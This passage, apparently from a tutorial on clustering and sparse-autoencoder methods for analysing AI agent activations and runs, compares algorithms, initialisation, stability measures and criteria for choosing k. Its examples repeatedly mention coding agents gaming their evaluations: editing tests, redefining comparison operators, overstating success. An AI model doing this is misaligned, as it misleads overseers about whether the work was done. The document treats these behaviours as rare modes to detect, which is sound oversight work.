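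The stricter graph gives no definite grouping for k = 2, because three eigenvectors share the eigenvalue zero and the result depends on which combination of them the software returns. *Construction of the similarity matrix for the spectral clustering method* (2019) therefore calls for a connected graph. In 2007 von Luxburg knew of no theoretical results on how the choice of graph affects the clusters, so it is sensible to try more than one.

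The graph can follow groups of almost any shape. If one ring of points surrounds another, k-means cannot tell them apart because their averages coincide, but links between neighbours run around each ring and rarely cross the gap. *Community detection in graphs* (2009) gives this as the reason for clustering the eigenvector coordinates instead of the original points.

### HDBSCAN

HDBSCAN treats a cluster as a dense region with sparser space around it. It takes the points, a minimum cluster size and the number of neighbours used to measure density, and returns clusters and a list of noise points. An older method, DBSCAN, links points within a fixed distance that the analyst has to choose. HDBSCAN in effect tries every distance and keeps the clusters that last over the widest range of distances.

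McInnes and Healy (2017), in *Accelerated Hierarchical Density Clustering*, describe how it works. Each point $a$ has a core distance $\kappa(a)$, the distance to a chosen nearest neighbour, say the fifth. It is small in dense regions and large in sparse ones. HDBSCAN then replaces the ordinary distance $d$ with the mutual reachability distance,

$$d_{\text{mreach}}(a,b)=\max\{\kappa(a),\kappa(b),d(a,b)\},$$

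which pushes isolated points away from everything else. Single linkage on these new distances produces a tree. HDBSCAN goes through the tree from the top and counts a division as real only if both parts reach the minimum cluster size. If one part is too small, its points simply drop out of the cluster.

To choose among the remaining clusters, HDBSCAN measures how long each one lasts. With $\lambda$ as one divided by the distance, the stability of a cluster $C$ is

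$$\sigma(C)=\sum_{x\in C}\left(\lambda_{\max,C}(x)-\lambda_{\min,C}(x)\right),$$

where $\lambda_{\min,C}(x)$ is the level at which the cluster appears and $\lambda_{\max,C}(x)$ the level at which point $x$ leaves it. The final clusters are the set with the greatest total stability in which no cluster overlaps another.

Suppose the minimum cluster size for the seven numbers is 3, and the core distance is the distance to the third-nearest point, counting the point itself. The core distances are then 2, 1 and 2 in each triple, and 19 for the number 30. The tree joins the points within each triple at distance 2, the two triples at 8, and 30 at 19. From the top of the tree down, 30 separates first, and one point is too few for a cluster. At 8 the other six points split into two clusters of three, each with a stability of 3 × (1/2 − 1/8) = 1.125. Their total stability of 2.25 exceeds the 0.80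 for a single cluster of all seven points, so the algorithm selects {0, 1, 2} and {10, 11, 12} as clusters and labels 30 as noise.

These are scikit-learn's default settings for HDBSCAN, except that the minimum cluster size is 3. The number of neighbours defaults to the minimum cluster size, so it is also 3. The algorithm uses Euclidean distance, selects clusters by stability, and does not allow a single cluster containing every point. With the default minimum size of 5, it would label all seven numbers as noise.

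The same choice gives a different answer in the separate package hdbscan. McInnes, Astels and Healy, in *Source code for hdbscan.hdbscan_*, describe the number of neighbours as including the point itself, but their code leaves it out. The core distance is then the distance to the third *other* point, which for every member of a triple lies in the opposite triple. This makes 2 and 10 join at 8, before 0 and 1 join at 10. Two separate groups of three never form, and all seven numbers become noise. Setting the number of neighbours to 2 restores the two groups. The discrepancy matters less with thousands of points, but a published result should still name the package and both settings.

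HDBSCAN can find curved groups and groups of different densities. McInnes and Healy reserve the word "clustering" for methods that may leave points out, and call methods such as k-means "partitioning". They argue that a method for exploring unfamiliar data should show when there are no clusters to find. That is a good argument for analysts looking for unlisted modes, but they still need to read the points left out as noise. In the seven numbers, for example, the stray 30 might be the one agent that behaved unusually.

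### Cost on large data

A day of agent traffic can contain millions of actions, too many for some algorithms. One round of k-means compares every point with k centres, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of points. A round of EM with full covariances multiplies that computation by roughly the number of coordinates.

Agglomerative clustering works with the distances between all pairs of points. According to *Bayesian Hierarchical Clustering with Exponential Family* (2015), the simplest version takes time proportional to $n^3$ for $n$ points, faster ones take $n^2\log n$, and single linkage takes $n^2$. Storing the distances also takes memory proportional to $n^2$. A million points have about 500 billion pairs, which would fill 4 terabytes at eight bytes per distance.

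Spectral clustering needs eigenvectors of an $n\times n$ matrix. Using a nearest-neighbour graph makes most of the matrix entries zero, which saves memory, but the computation is still slow when both $n$ and $k$ are large. The original HDBSCAN took time proportional to $n^2$. McInnes and Healy's accelerated version approaches $n\log n$ on many data sets by skipping pairs of points that cannot affect the result. It can usually skip fewer pairs in hundreds of dimensions, where distances are nearly equal.

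*Scaling up Discovery of Latent Concepts in Deep NLP Models* (Hawasly, Dalvi and Durrani, 2024) compared agglomerative clustering, k-means and the Leaders algorithm on real activations. Earlier work had used agglomerative clustering to find groups of related words in BERT, a language model from 2018, but could handle only limited amounts of text. The Leaders algorithm first replaces nearby points with their average and then clusters the averages agglomeratively. Each method produced 600 clusters from a version of BERT trained to label parts of speech. A cluster counted as aligned if at least 95% of its words had the same part-of-speech tag.

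| Method | Activations | Aligned clusters, layer 12 | Processor time | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agglomerative, Ward linkage | 245,000 | 47.8% | 13.8 hours | 450 GB |
| Leaders, then agglomerative | 906,000 | 62.0% | 14.2 hours | 421 GB |
| k-means, 10 restarts | 906,000 | 68.3% | 9.0 hours | 14 GB |

The times and memory are averages over three layers. K-means handled nearly four times as much data as plain agglomerative clustering with about 3% of the memory. The extra data doesn't explain all of k-means' lead in aligned clusters, since it aligned 60.2% of its clusters when both methods used the same 245,000 activations. Both methods covered the same 60% of the part-of-speech tags on that smaller set, and k-means covered 75.5% with all the data.

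The ranking varied by task and model. Leaders had slightly higher combined scores than k-means in two layers on a task with more complex grammatical labels, and the two were level on the multilingual model XLM-RoBERTa. The comparison is also weak evidence about the shape of groups, because Ward's linkage and k-means are both designed to keep squared error small. Parts of speech are common, known categories, so a method that recovers them well may still miss a behaviour that appears in one run out of a thousand.

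### Matching the algorithm to the shape of the data

An analyst rarely knows the shape of the groups beforehand, but the likely failures differ enough to guide the choice.

| Pattern in the data | Suitable choice | What can go wrong elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Compact, well-separated clumps | k-means, or Ward linkage on small data | HDBSCAN may discard the edges as noise |
| Elongated or curved groups | HDBSCAN or spectral clustering | k-means cuts them into pieces |
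| Overlapping groups | Gaussian mixture | HDBSCAN merges them |
| Smooth variation | No clustering; describe each point's position | k-means and mixtures draw arbitrary borders |

Gaussian mixtures and HDBSCAN differ most when groups overlap. If two equally large bell-shaped groups each have a standard deviation of 1 and their means are 1.8 apart, their combined density has a single peak, so there is no sparse region where HDBSCAN could divide them. A Gaussian mixture can still recover both groups if they really are bell-shaped and there is enough data. But two components also fit a single lopsided group better than one does, so a better fit doesn't prove that there are two behaviour modes.

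When data vary smoothly instead of forming distinct groups, HDBSCAN can indicate this by putting everything in a single cluster, as it did with von Wegner and Hermann's brain recordings. In scikit-learn, the analyst has to explicitly allow a single cluster. Otherwise, the software returns either several clusters or none.

Bäuerle, Jönsson and Ropinski (2022), in *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)*, used HDBSCAN to find groups of images that a layer of an image-recognition network treats alike. They ruled out k-means because nobody knows how many such groups a layer contains, and DBSCAN because its distance setting needed adjusting for each network and data set. Before clustering, they divided each unit's activations by the largest absolute value for that unit. They set the minimum cluster size to 5 and took the smallest clusters, at the ends of HDBSCAN's cluster tree, rather than the most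 stable ones, because large groups were hard to interpret by eye.

HDBSCAN gave Bäuerle and colleagues groups that people could name. Eight machine-learning practitioners, shown several groups of images without labels, mostly agreed on what each had in common. However, the groups varied with the subset of images, and larger samples generally produced more groups, so the analyst still influenced their number without setting k. Bäuerle and colleagues had a reasonable argument for HDBSCAN, but they reported no k-means results for comparison, so they had no evidence that k-means would have found worse groups.

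Hawasly and colleagues were also unsure what k should be, but they still chose k-means. They took k = 600 from earlier work, which had found that 600 to 1,000 clusters gave a fair balance between too fine and too coarse. They wanted to process as much text as possible, whereas the image researchers worked with about 12,000 images for their larger networks and could use a slower method.

### Clusters and sparse autoencoders

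K-means and HDBSCAN place each point in at most one group, and even a Gaussian mixture assumes that each point came from a single component. An activation may instead reflect several things at once, such as the programming language, the kind of task and an intention to edit the tests. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to separate such properties. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that learns to rebuild another network's activations from a few active features out of a long list:

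$$x\approx b+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i.$$

Here $b$ is a constant, $d_i$ is the direction that belongs to feature $i$, and $f_i(x)\ge 0$ is the strength of that feature in the activation $x$. In a common version, training minimises

$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(x),$$

where $\hat x$ is the rebuilt activation and $\lambda$ now sets the price of using features. The first term rewards accuracy. The second keeps most strengths at zero, so that each activation has a short description.

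K-means is an extreme case of the same formula. It approximates each point by one centre with a weight of 1, $x\approx c_j$, and discards the remainder. With k = 3, it would approximate each of the seven numbers as 1, 11 or 30.

Describing each run with several features matters when properties can occur in any combination. Suppose agents work in ten programming languages on ten kinds of task, and may or may not edit their tests in each setting, which makes 200 combinations. Clustering might produce a cluster for each combination, with test edits spread over 100 of them, or it might group runs by language and mix test edits with honest work. A sparse autoencoder could describe the same data with 21 features, one of which represents test edits across all languages and tasks. It could also represent cheating with its own feature in the four runs at (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1), which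 k-means with k = 2 separated by task but not by cheating.

Features also suit properties that vary by degree, such as how much an agent overstates its success, because a feature's strength can represent the degree without a cutoff.

Clustering works better than a sparse autoencoder when behaviour modes are mutually exclusive and differ in many ways at once. For example, an agent that gives up on a task and starts tampering with the tests may read different files, run different commands and write different explanations. Clustering can group these differences into one mode that an analyst can inspect, whereas a sparse autoencoder may spread them over dozens of features without showing that they belong together.

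Whether to use separate clusters or a list of features can depend on what each point represents. Zhong and colleagues found four ways of cheating. A single action will usually show only one of them, so separate clusters make sense for actions. Over a whole run, a model may edit a test and later redefine a comparison operator, and then a list of features describes the run better than membership in one group.

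The analyst chooses a sparse autoencoder's number of features and its sparsity penalty $\lambda$, and training starts from random values, so the learned features can vary. A property that appears in very few activations contributes little to the total error, so training may not give it a feature. A feature can also help to reconstruct an activation without playing a part in the model's behaviour. There are often many thousands of features, too many to read through. One way to narrow the search is to describe each run by its feature strengths and cluster those descriptions. The strongest features in a cluster then suggest what its runs have in common.

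## Why different starting points give different clusters

Two analysts who run k-means on the same data can get different clusters if they start from different centres. This can happen even with k = 2 and just the seven coding agents that ran their tests 0, 1, 2, 10, 11, 12 and 30 times.

### Local optima

With starting centres at 1 and 12, the border between the clusters lies at 6.5. The lower centre stays at 1, and the upper one moves to 15.75, the average of 10, 11, 12 and 30. The border shifts to 8.375, but no number changes cluster, so the algorithm stops with the clusters {0, 1, 2} and {10, 11, 12, 30}. The total squared error is 274.75.

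With starting centres at 1 and 30, k-means reaches the best division, {0, 1, 2, 10, 11, 12} and {30}, which has an error of 154 and is also stable.

The answer with an error of 274.75 is a local optimum, which means that no small step of the algorithm improves it, though a better answer exists. Moving 10, 11 and 12 into the lower cluster together would cut the error to 154. But k-means moves a number only if another centre is nearer, and all three are nearer to their current centre, 15.75, than to the lower cluster's centre, 1. Moving the 10 alone would raise the error to 291.4.

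Analysts often start k-means from k data points picked at random. The seven numbers form 21 possible starting pairs, of which twelve lead to the error of 274.75 and seven to the best answer. Starting from 10 and 11 leads to another stable answer, {0, 1, 2, 10} and {11, 12, 30}, with an error of 291.4. With the remaining pair, 10 and 12, the number 11 is equally far from both centres, so the outcome depends on how the software breaks ties. An analyst who runs k-means once from random points will miss the best answer more than 60% of the time, and the output won't show that this has happened.

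### Spreading out the centres with k-means++

Arthur and Vassilvitskii (2007), in *k-means++*, proposed a better way to choose the starting centres. The first centre is a data point picked at random. Each further centre is also a data point, but distant points have a higher chance. If $D(x)$ is the distance from point $x$ to the nearest centre chosen so far, the chance of picking $x$ next is

$$P(x)=\frac{D(x)^2}{\sum_{y} D(y)^2}.$$

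After k centres, the usual k-means steps begin.

Suppose the first centre is 1. The squared distances to 0, 2, 10, 11, 12 and 30 are 1, 1, 81, 100, 121 and 841, which add up to 1,145. k-means++ picks 30 as the next centre with probability 841/1,145, or 73%. A uniform choice among the six remaining numbers would pick it with probability 1/6, or 17%. Averaged over all possible first centres, k-means++ leads to the best answer about 69% of the time.

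Arthur and Vassilvitskii also proved a guarantee. If $J$ is the total squared error and $J_{\text{best}}$ the lowest possible one, then

$$\mathbb{E}[J]\le 8(\ln k+2)\,J_{\text{best}}.$$

This bound already holds for the starting centres, before k-means improves them. For k = 10, the expected error is at most about 34 times the lowest possible.

The guarantee applies to the average over many random starts, so a single run can do worse. It covers only the error, and a grouping with a low error may still put the wrong points together. The guarantee can also be too loose to be useful. For the seven numbers, it limits the expected error to about 3,318, but putting all seven in a single cluster gives an error of 648.

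*Improved Guarantees for k-means++ and k-means++ Parallel* (Makarychev, Reddy and Shan, 2020) later reduced the 8 in this bound to a 5. *The Exact Approximation Ratio of k-means++* (2026) puts the worst-case factor between $2H_{k-1}+2$ and $2H_{k-2}+5$, where $H_n=1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1n$. For k = 10, this means the worst-case expected error is between 7.7 and 10.4 times the lowest possible error. The factor has to grow with k, because Arthur and Vassilvitskii constructed data on which the expected error is about $2\ln k$ times the lowest.

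### How many restarts are enough

The usual precaution is to run k-means from several random starts and keep the result with the lowest error. If one run finds the best clustering with probability $p$, then at least one of $R$ runs finds it with probability $1-(1-p)^R$. For the seven numbers with uniform starts, $p$ is at least 1/3, so the chance that at least one of ten runs finds the best clustering is at least 98%.

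The number of restarts needed grows quickly with the number of groups. Suppose the data contain k equally large groups and the analyst picks k starting points at random. Each starting point can fall in any of the k groups, which makes $k^k$ equally likely combinations. In $k!$ of them, every group gets exactly one point. The chance of a start with one centre in each group is therefore

$$\frac{k!}{k^k},$$

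which is 3.8% for k = 5 and 0.036% for k = 10. To have a 95% chance of at least one such start, an analyst would need 77 runs for five groups and about 8,250 for ten.

An uneven start does no harm if the groups are close enough for the centres to move between them. When the groups are far apart, one centre can get stuck between two groups while two others share a single group. Arthur and Vassilvitskii saw this in simulated data with 25 tight, distant groups, where uniform random starts have about a 1 in 6 billion chance of putting one centre in each group. They ran k-means 20 times from uniform starts and 20 times from k-means++ starts, with k = 25. The uniform runs always merged some groups, and the best k-means++ run had an error 99.92% lower than the best uniform run. With k = 50, the best runs differed by only 0.53%, presumably because the spare centres covered the groups that an uneven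 start would have missed.

Gaussian mixtures have the same problem, even in favourable conditions. *Local Maxima in the Likelihood of Gaussian Mixture Models* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) disproved a conjecture that bad local optima would disappear with infinite data and round, equally common, well-separated components. The counterexample has three true components, two near each other and one far away. One fitted component can settle between the two neighbours while the other two share the distant one, and small adjustments make the fit worse.

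They also constructed mixtures of $M$ components on which expectation-maximisation (EM) fails from random starts with probability at least $1-e^{-cM}$, where $c$ is a positive constant. The components form two distant groups of equal size, each group splits into two smaller ones in the same way, and so on. A start succeeds only if the starting centres are divided suitably among the groups at every level. According to the recursion in their proof, the chance is at most about 8% for 8 components and 0.1% for 16. The result means that more data cannot make up for a poor start, but it doesn't give a failure rate for ordinary use, because real data need not have this nested structure.

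### Measuring agreement with the adjusted Rand index

To find out how much two results differ, an analyst can't simply compare cluster numbers, since cluster 1 in one run may be cluster 2 in another. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) avoids this by looking at pairs of points. Let $N$ be the number of pairs, $A$ the number that share a cluster in one grouping, $B$ the number that do so in the other, and $S$ the number that do so in both. Then

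$$\text{ARI}=\frac{S-AB/N}{\tfrac12(A+B)-AB/N}.$$

The term $AB/N$ is the number of shared pairs to expect by chance. Identical groupings score 1, and unrelated ones score about 0.

Seven numbers form 21 pairs. The grouping {0, 1, 2, 10, 11, 12} and {30} puts 15 of those pairs in the same cluster, and the grouping {0, 1, 2} and {10, 11, 12, 30} puts 9. Six pairs share a cluster in both groupings, compared with 15 × 9/21, or 6.43, expected by chance. The ARI is (6 − 6.43)/(12 − 6.43), or −0.08. Two stable k-means groupings of the same data can therefore agree slightly less than expected by chance.

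The ARI is barely affected by small clusters, because large clusters contain most of the pairs. Suppose one analysis divides 10,000 runs into two clusters of 4,990 each and one cluster of 20, which contains the runs in which agents edited their tests. Another analysis adds those 20 runs to one of the large clusters. The ARI between the two analyses is 0.996, even though the second lacks the cluster that mattered.

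### Combining runs and reporting the spread

Consensus clustering combines the results of all the runs instead of keeping only the one with the lowest error. For every pair of points, the analyst calculates the share of runs in which the two ended up in the same cluster. The analyst then uses these shares as similarities for a final clustering, which is often agglomerative.

Suppose 60 of 100 runs on the seven numbers end at {0, 1, 2} and {10, 11, 12, 30}, and 40 end at {0, 1, 2, 10, 11, 12} and {30}. The numbers within each triple share a cluster in every run. Numbers from different triples share one in 40% of runs, and 30 joins 10, 11 and 12 in 60%. If the analyst links only pairs that share a cluster in at least 80% of runs, the result is three groups, {0, 1, 2}, {10, 11, 12} and {30}. Most people would see the same groups, although every run had only two clusters.

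Consensus clustering, like agglomerative clustering, works with all pairs of points, so large data sets need sampling or an approximation. It also keeps the groupings that most runs agree on, so if 3 runs out of 20 separate a small group of test edits and 17 merge it with honest work, the consensus will merge it too. Clusters that appear in only a few runs are worth reading before the analyst discards them.

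Published results should include the number of runs, how the starting centres were chosen, and the range of errors and ARI values across runs. The analyst should also check how often each cluster recurs, for example by finding its closest match in every other run and dividing the number of points the two clusters share by the number in at least one of them. In the example with 10,000 runs, the closest match for the cluster of 20 test edits is a cluster of 5,010, so the score is only 0.4%. This low score shows that the small cluster was lost, which was not apparent from the ARI.

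### Why low error and stability are not enough

The k-means clustering with the lowest error has the most compact clusters, but these may not be the most informative. Compared with the three obvious groups in the seven numbers, the lowest-error clustering has an ARI of 0.28, while the local optimum with an error of 274.75 has an ARI of 0.70. The first singles out the unusual agent and the second separates the two triples, so which is more useful depends on the question.

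In the earlier example of four runs, grouping by task has a much lower error than grouping by honesty, so extra restarts only make k-means more likely to find the task grouping. If several runs have similar errors but a low ARI with one another, reading a few transcripts from each is a better way to choose between them than comparing small differences in error.

Stable results can also be wrong. When k-means divides evenly spread scores into two clusters, almost any start puts the border near the middle, so the ARI between runs is close to 1 even though the scores form no separate groups. Some analysts also use stability to choose k, but it shows only that a procedure keeps returning the same answer. That answer may reflect the shape of the data, as in von Wegner and Hermann's simulations, or a shared bias in the representation.

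### Separating three sources of variation

Results can differ because of the starting centres, the sampled data, or the random seed used in training, which is the number that fixes a program's random choices. The analyst varies one of these at a time to tell their effects apart.

To test whether the clusters depend on the starting centres, the analyst repeats the clustering on the same points with different starting centres. Agglomerative clustering and HDBSCAN have no random starting centres, so their results don't vary for this reason.

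To test how much the clusters depend on the sampled data, the analyst clusters several random subsets and compares the groupings on the points they share. Each subset needs enough restarts that differences caused by bad starts aren't mistaken for effects of the data. Even one point can change the result. Without the agent with 30 test runs, the best two clusters are {0, 1, 2} and {10, 11, 12}, but including it puts those six numbers in a single cluster. Bäuerle and colleagues found that HDBSCAN's results also depend on the sample.

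The training seed can belong to the AI system or to a tool that the analyst trains to study it. Retraining a language model with a new seed produces a different system, which may really have different modes. Someone studying one deployed model has no reason to average over those differences. A sparse autoencoder, however, is one of the analyst's tools. If its seed changes the features it learns, the clusters that the analyst builds from those features can change too.

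### Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how much the random seed matters. They trained two sparse autoencoders, each with about 32,000 features, on one layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. Both received the same data in the same order, and only their random starting weights differed.

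Each feature has two sets of weights, one that detects it in an activation and one that rebuilds the activation from it. Paulo and Belrose matched the features one to one, separately for each set, to maximize the total cosine similarity. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings chose the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7. Only 42% of the features met this test. The figure was 30% for about 131,000 features from Llama 3 8B, a larger model.

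The mismatch remained with more seeds. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine autoencoders on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the others. Some of these features had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but its closest match in another run responded to single characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to the many local optima of the training objective. They conclude that a sparse autoencoder is a useful way to divide up activations but doesn't give a complete list of the features the model uses.

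Autoencoders with the older sparsity penalty agreed more across seeds than the TopK autoencoders in the main comparison, which keep a fixed number of the strongest features for each activation and set the rest to zero. Autoencoders with larger dictionaries (longer lists of features) agreed less, and longer training increased agreement.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) reply in *Position* that high consistency is possible. Their TopK autoencoders on Pythia-160M reached an average similarity of about 0.80 between matched features. This doesn't directly contradict the 42%, which is the share of features above a threshold, not an average similarity. They also used half as many features and selected the training settings that gave the most consistent results. Their study shows that careful choices can improve consistency, but not that an arbitrary autoencoder will be consistent.

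They also found a case in which differences between runs don't indicate error. They trained autoencoders with 160 features on simulated data with 80 true features. The learned features had an average similarity of 0.95 to the true ones, but only 0.77 to those from other runs. When an autoencoder has more features than the data requires, each run can represent the same true feature in a different way.

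*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) offers a related explanation. The team trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, changing only the seed. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. The unstable features were hard to reproduce individually, but together they covered much the same region of activation space each time, just as differently rotated axes can describe the same map.

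About 8% of features were still unstable after training on 10 billion tokens. Removing the unstable features had little effect on how well the autoencoder rebuilt activations, and many of them responded to punctuation or fragments of words. This is only partly reassuring for anyone looking for rare modes, since removing a feature for a rare but dangerous behaviour would also have little effect on the average error. Song and colleagues found that the rarest features had an average similarity of 0.51 between runs, compared with 0.96 for the most common.

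Gerasimov and colleagues also built a kind of consensus dictionary. They pooled features from several runs, removed near-duplicates, kept the features most likely to reappear, and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It rebuilt activations almost as well as an ordinary autoencoder. As with consensus clustering, selecting for recurrence can discard a rare feature that only one run found.

The amount of training data also affects which features an autoencoder finds. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on small samples with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of autoencoder on Google's Gemma-2-2B, 2% of features closely matched the reference after training on 5 million tokens, and 29% did after 50 million. Yet the autoencoder trained on 5 million tokens rebuilt activations nearly as well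 as the reference. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that another training run would find the same features.

Agreement between autoencoders can be misleading if they share a seed. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every autoencoder in its public Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. They suspect this explains why an earlier comparison matched features across layers so successfully.

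An analyst who clusters runs by their feature strengths can train a second autoencoder with a new seed, repeat the clustering and calculate the ARI. This doesn't require matching the features, because the ARI compares only how the runs are grouped. If a second training run would take too much compute, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) suggest a less demanding check on the features themselves. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, they used six statistics from a single autoencoder to predict which features would reappear under other seeds. Given one stable and one unstable feature, the prediction ranked the stable one higher about 87% of the time, compared with 61% when it used only how often each feature was active.

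The most informative statistic was how close a feature lay to its nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Features in crowded regions reappeared more often, although Lim and colleagues had expected isolated features to be more stable. The predictor worked almost as well on larger Pythia models. On GPT-2, it did worse than chance until they rescaled the statistics to that model, so an analyst should do the same before applying it to a new model family.

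## Choosing the number of clusters

K-means, Gaussian mixtures and spectral clustering all need the number of clusters, k, before they start. Squared error can be used to rank k-means runs with the same k, but it can't be used to choose k, because the lowest achievable error keeps falling as k grows until it reaches zero. Schubert (2022) explains why in *Stop using the elbow criterion for k-means*. Adding a centre to the best k centres, at any data point with nonzero error, reduces that point's error to zero and doesn't increase the error of any other point.

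Seven agents ran their tests 0, 1, 2, 10, 11, 12 and 30 times. The lowest possible error for grouping them falls with each added cluster. The table also lists two criteria designed to correct for this.

| k | Best error | Mean silhouette | Variance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 647.7 | undefined | undefined |
| 2 | 154 | 0.61 | 16.0 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.74 | 321.9 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 0.44 | 258.1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.14 | 323.4 |

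With k = 7, every agent has its own cluster and the error is zero. An analyst who only minimised the error would therefore always choose k = 7.

The error can rise with k if k-means gets stuck in a local optimum. For k = 3, the clusters {0}, {1, 2} and {10, 11, 12, 30} are a local optimum with an error of 273.25, well above the best error for k = 2. An increase anywhere in a plot of error against k is a sign of too few restarts.

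### The elbow and the variance ratio

Many analysts plot the error against k and look for an elbow, the point where the curve stops falling steeply and flattens out. The assumption is that separating two real groups reduces the error much more than splitting one real group. Tibshirani and Walther (2005) call the rule "statistical folklore".

For the seven numbers, going from one cluster to two reduces the error by 494, adding a third reduces it by 150, and adding a fourth reduces it by 1.5. On a linear axis, an analyst could reasonably put the elbow at k = 2 or k = 3. On a logarithmic axis, k = 3 stands out much more clearly, because the error falls by a factor of 4.2, then 38.5, then 1.6. The analyst's choice of k can therefore depend on the scale of the axis, which it shouldn't.

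Schubert tried the elbow method on five artificial data sets, including one with evenly scattered points and one with a single bell-shaped cloud. The curves all looked similar. Programs that locate the elbow automatically did no better. One of them, Kneedle, found 8 clusters in a data set with 25 when the plot ran to k = 50, and 10 when it ran to k = 100. It also found 4 or 5 clusters in the evenly scattered points.

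Schubert would like teachers to drop the elbow and reviewers to reject conclusions that rest on it. One of the replacements he suggests is the variance ratio criterion from the 1970s:

$$\text{VRC}_k=\frac{(J_1-J_k)/(k-1)}{J_k/(n-k)},$$

where $J_k$ is the error with k clusters and $n$ the number of points. The analyst picks the k with the highest value. This compares the spread between clusters with the spread inside them and charges for each extra cluster. Like k-means, it assumes compact groups of similar width.

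It found all 25 clusters in Schubert's data. On the seven numbers it rates five clusters very slightly better than three, though so few points are a harsh test. It can't return k = 1, because the formula would divide by zero. On the evenly scattered points it chose 9 clusters when the search went up to 10, and 20 when the search went up to 25.

### The silhouette

Rousseeuw (1987), in *Silhouettes*, proposed scoring each point by how much better it fits its own cluster than the next one. Let $a(i)$ be the average distance from point $i$ to the other members of its cluster, and $b(i)$ the average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The silhouette is

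$$s(i)=\frac{b(i)-a(i)}{\max\{a(i),b(i)\}}.$$

A point's silhouette score runs from −1 to 1. A value near 1 means the point sits well inside its cluster, and a value near 0 means it lies between two clusters. The analyst averages the scores over all points for each candidate number of clusters, k, and chooses the k with the highest mean.

When the seven numbers are grouped as {0, 1, 2}, {10, 11, 12} and {30}, the number 0 is on average 1.5 away from the other members of its group and 11 away from {10, 11, 12}, so its silhouette score is (11 − 1.5)/11, or 0.86. The mean score over all seven numbers is 0.74. Separating only {30} from the rest gives a mean of 0.61, and separating only {0, 1, 2} gives 0.55. The mean silhouette score is therefore highest for the grouping that most people see.

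The 30 adds nothing to the first two of those means because it is alone in its cluster. With no other points in the cluster, $a(i)$ is undefined, and by convention the point scores 0. If it scored 1 instead, the mean for three groups would rise from 0.74 to 0.88. The convention stops the criterion from rewarding a split into single points, but it also gives no credit for isolating one truly unusual run.

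The silhouette is defined only for two or more clusters, so it also can't show that there are none. Ten thousand scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 have a mean silhouette of about 0.63 when k-means cuts them in half, slightly higher than the value for {30} against the rest. A fairly high value is therefore no evidence of separate groups. Touching groups cause the opposite error of finding too few clusters. In Schubert's data with 25 clusters, selecting by silhouette gave 21, because some neighbouring clusters were left together.

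### The gap statistic

The gap statistic asks how much lower the error is than it would be for data without clusters. Tibshirani, Walther and Hastie (2001), in *Estimating the number of clusters in a data set*, proposed it, and their simulations found that it usually outperformed earlier criteria. The analyst generates many artificial data sets, usually by scattering points evenly over the range of the real data, and clusters each one. Then

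$$\text{Gap}_k=\mathbb E[\log J'_k]-\log J_k,$$

where $J'_k$ is the error on the artificial data. The usual rule takes the smallest k for which

$$\text{Gap}_k\ge\text{Gap}_{k+1}-s_{k+1},$$

where $s_{k+1}$ allows for the random variation between the artificial data sets. Unlike the silhouette, the rule can return k = 1.

For a large, evenly spread sample on a line, the error is proportional to $1/k^2$, so it falls by a factor of 4 from one cluster to two and by 2.25 from two to three. For the seven numbers, the factors are 4.2 and 38.5. Measured against that reference, the gap rises by only 0.05 from k = 1 to k = 2 and then by 2.8 from k = 2 to k = 3. It falls slightly at k = 4, so its first peak is at k = 3. It is higher still at k = 5, but a reference for a large sample is no longer a fair comparison when most clusters contain a single agent. The usual rule picks the smallest acceptable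 k, and it would probably return 1 here because, with seven points, a rise of 0.05 is far smaller than the random variation. This can easily happen when groups lie inside larger groups or near an extreme outlier, so it helps to look at the whole curve.

The result also depends on how data "without clusters" are defined. The R function described in R Documentation's *clusGap* can scatter the artificial points in a box aligned with either the original axes or the data's principal components, and the two boxes can differ a lot for elongated data. Schubert found that the gap statistic correctly gave one cluster for a single bell-shaped cloud but failed on evenly scattered points, which is surprising because its own reference data are evenly scattered.

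### BIC for mixtures

A Gaussian mixture is a probability model, so the analyst can ask whether an extra component improves the fit enough to justify its parameters. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is

$$\text{BIC}_k=p_k\ln n-2\ln\hat L_k,$$

where $\hat L_k$ is the likelihood of the data under the fitted model and $p_k$ the number of values the model had to estimate. Lower is better. (Some software reverses the sign.) If all components must share one width, the BIC for the seven numbers is about 55 for one component, 55 for two and 42 for three, and it rises again for four. Separate widths make the criterion useless here, because the component on the number 30 can again shrink to zero width.

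Using BIC assumes that each group has the shape of a single component, so with enough data it will fit two or more components to a lopsided group. The extra components help describe the distribution, but counting each one as a mode gives too many modes.

The shape allowed for each component matters even more in many dimensions. For activations with 768 coordinates, a component with a full covariance matrix adds 296,065 parameters. With 10,000 runs, it must raise the log-likelihood by about 1.4 million for BIC to favour adding it, and a group of 20 runs is very unlikely to produce that increase. A round component with its own width adds 770 parameters and needs an increase of only about 3,500.

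According to Schubert, the BIC formula in the original X-means appears to contain an error. X-means increases k for as long as BIC improves, and on the evenly scattered points it returned 25 clusters, the maximum allowed. A corrected version returned the intended number on all five data sets.

### The eigengap

Spectral clustering has a criterion of its own. Arrange the eigenvalues of the graph's Laplacian matrix from smallest to largest, $\lambda_1\le\lambda_2\le\dots$, and choose the k with the largest gap

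$$\lambda_{k+1}-\lambda_k.$$

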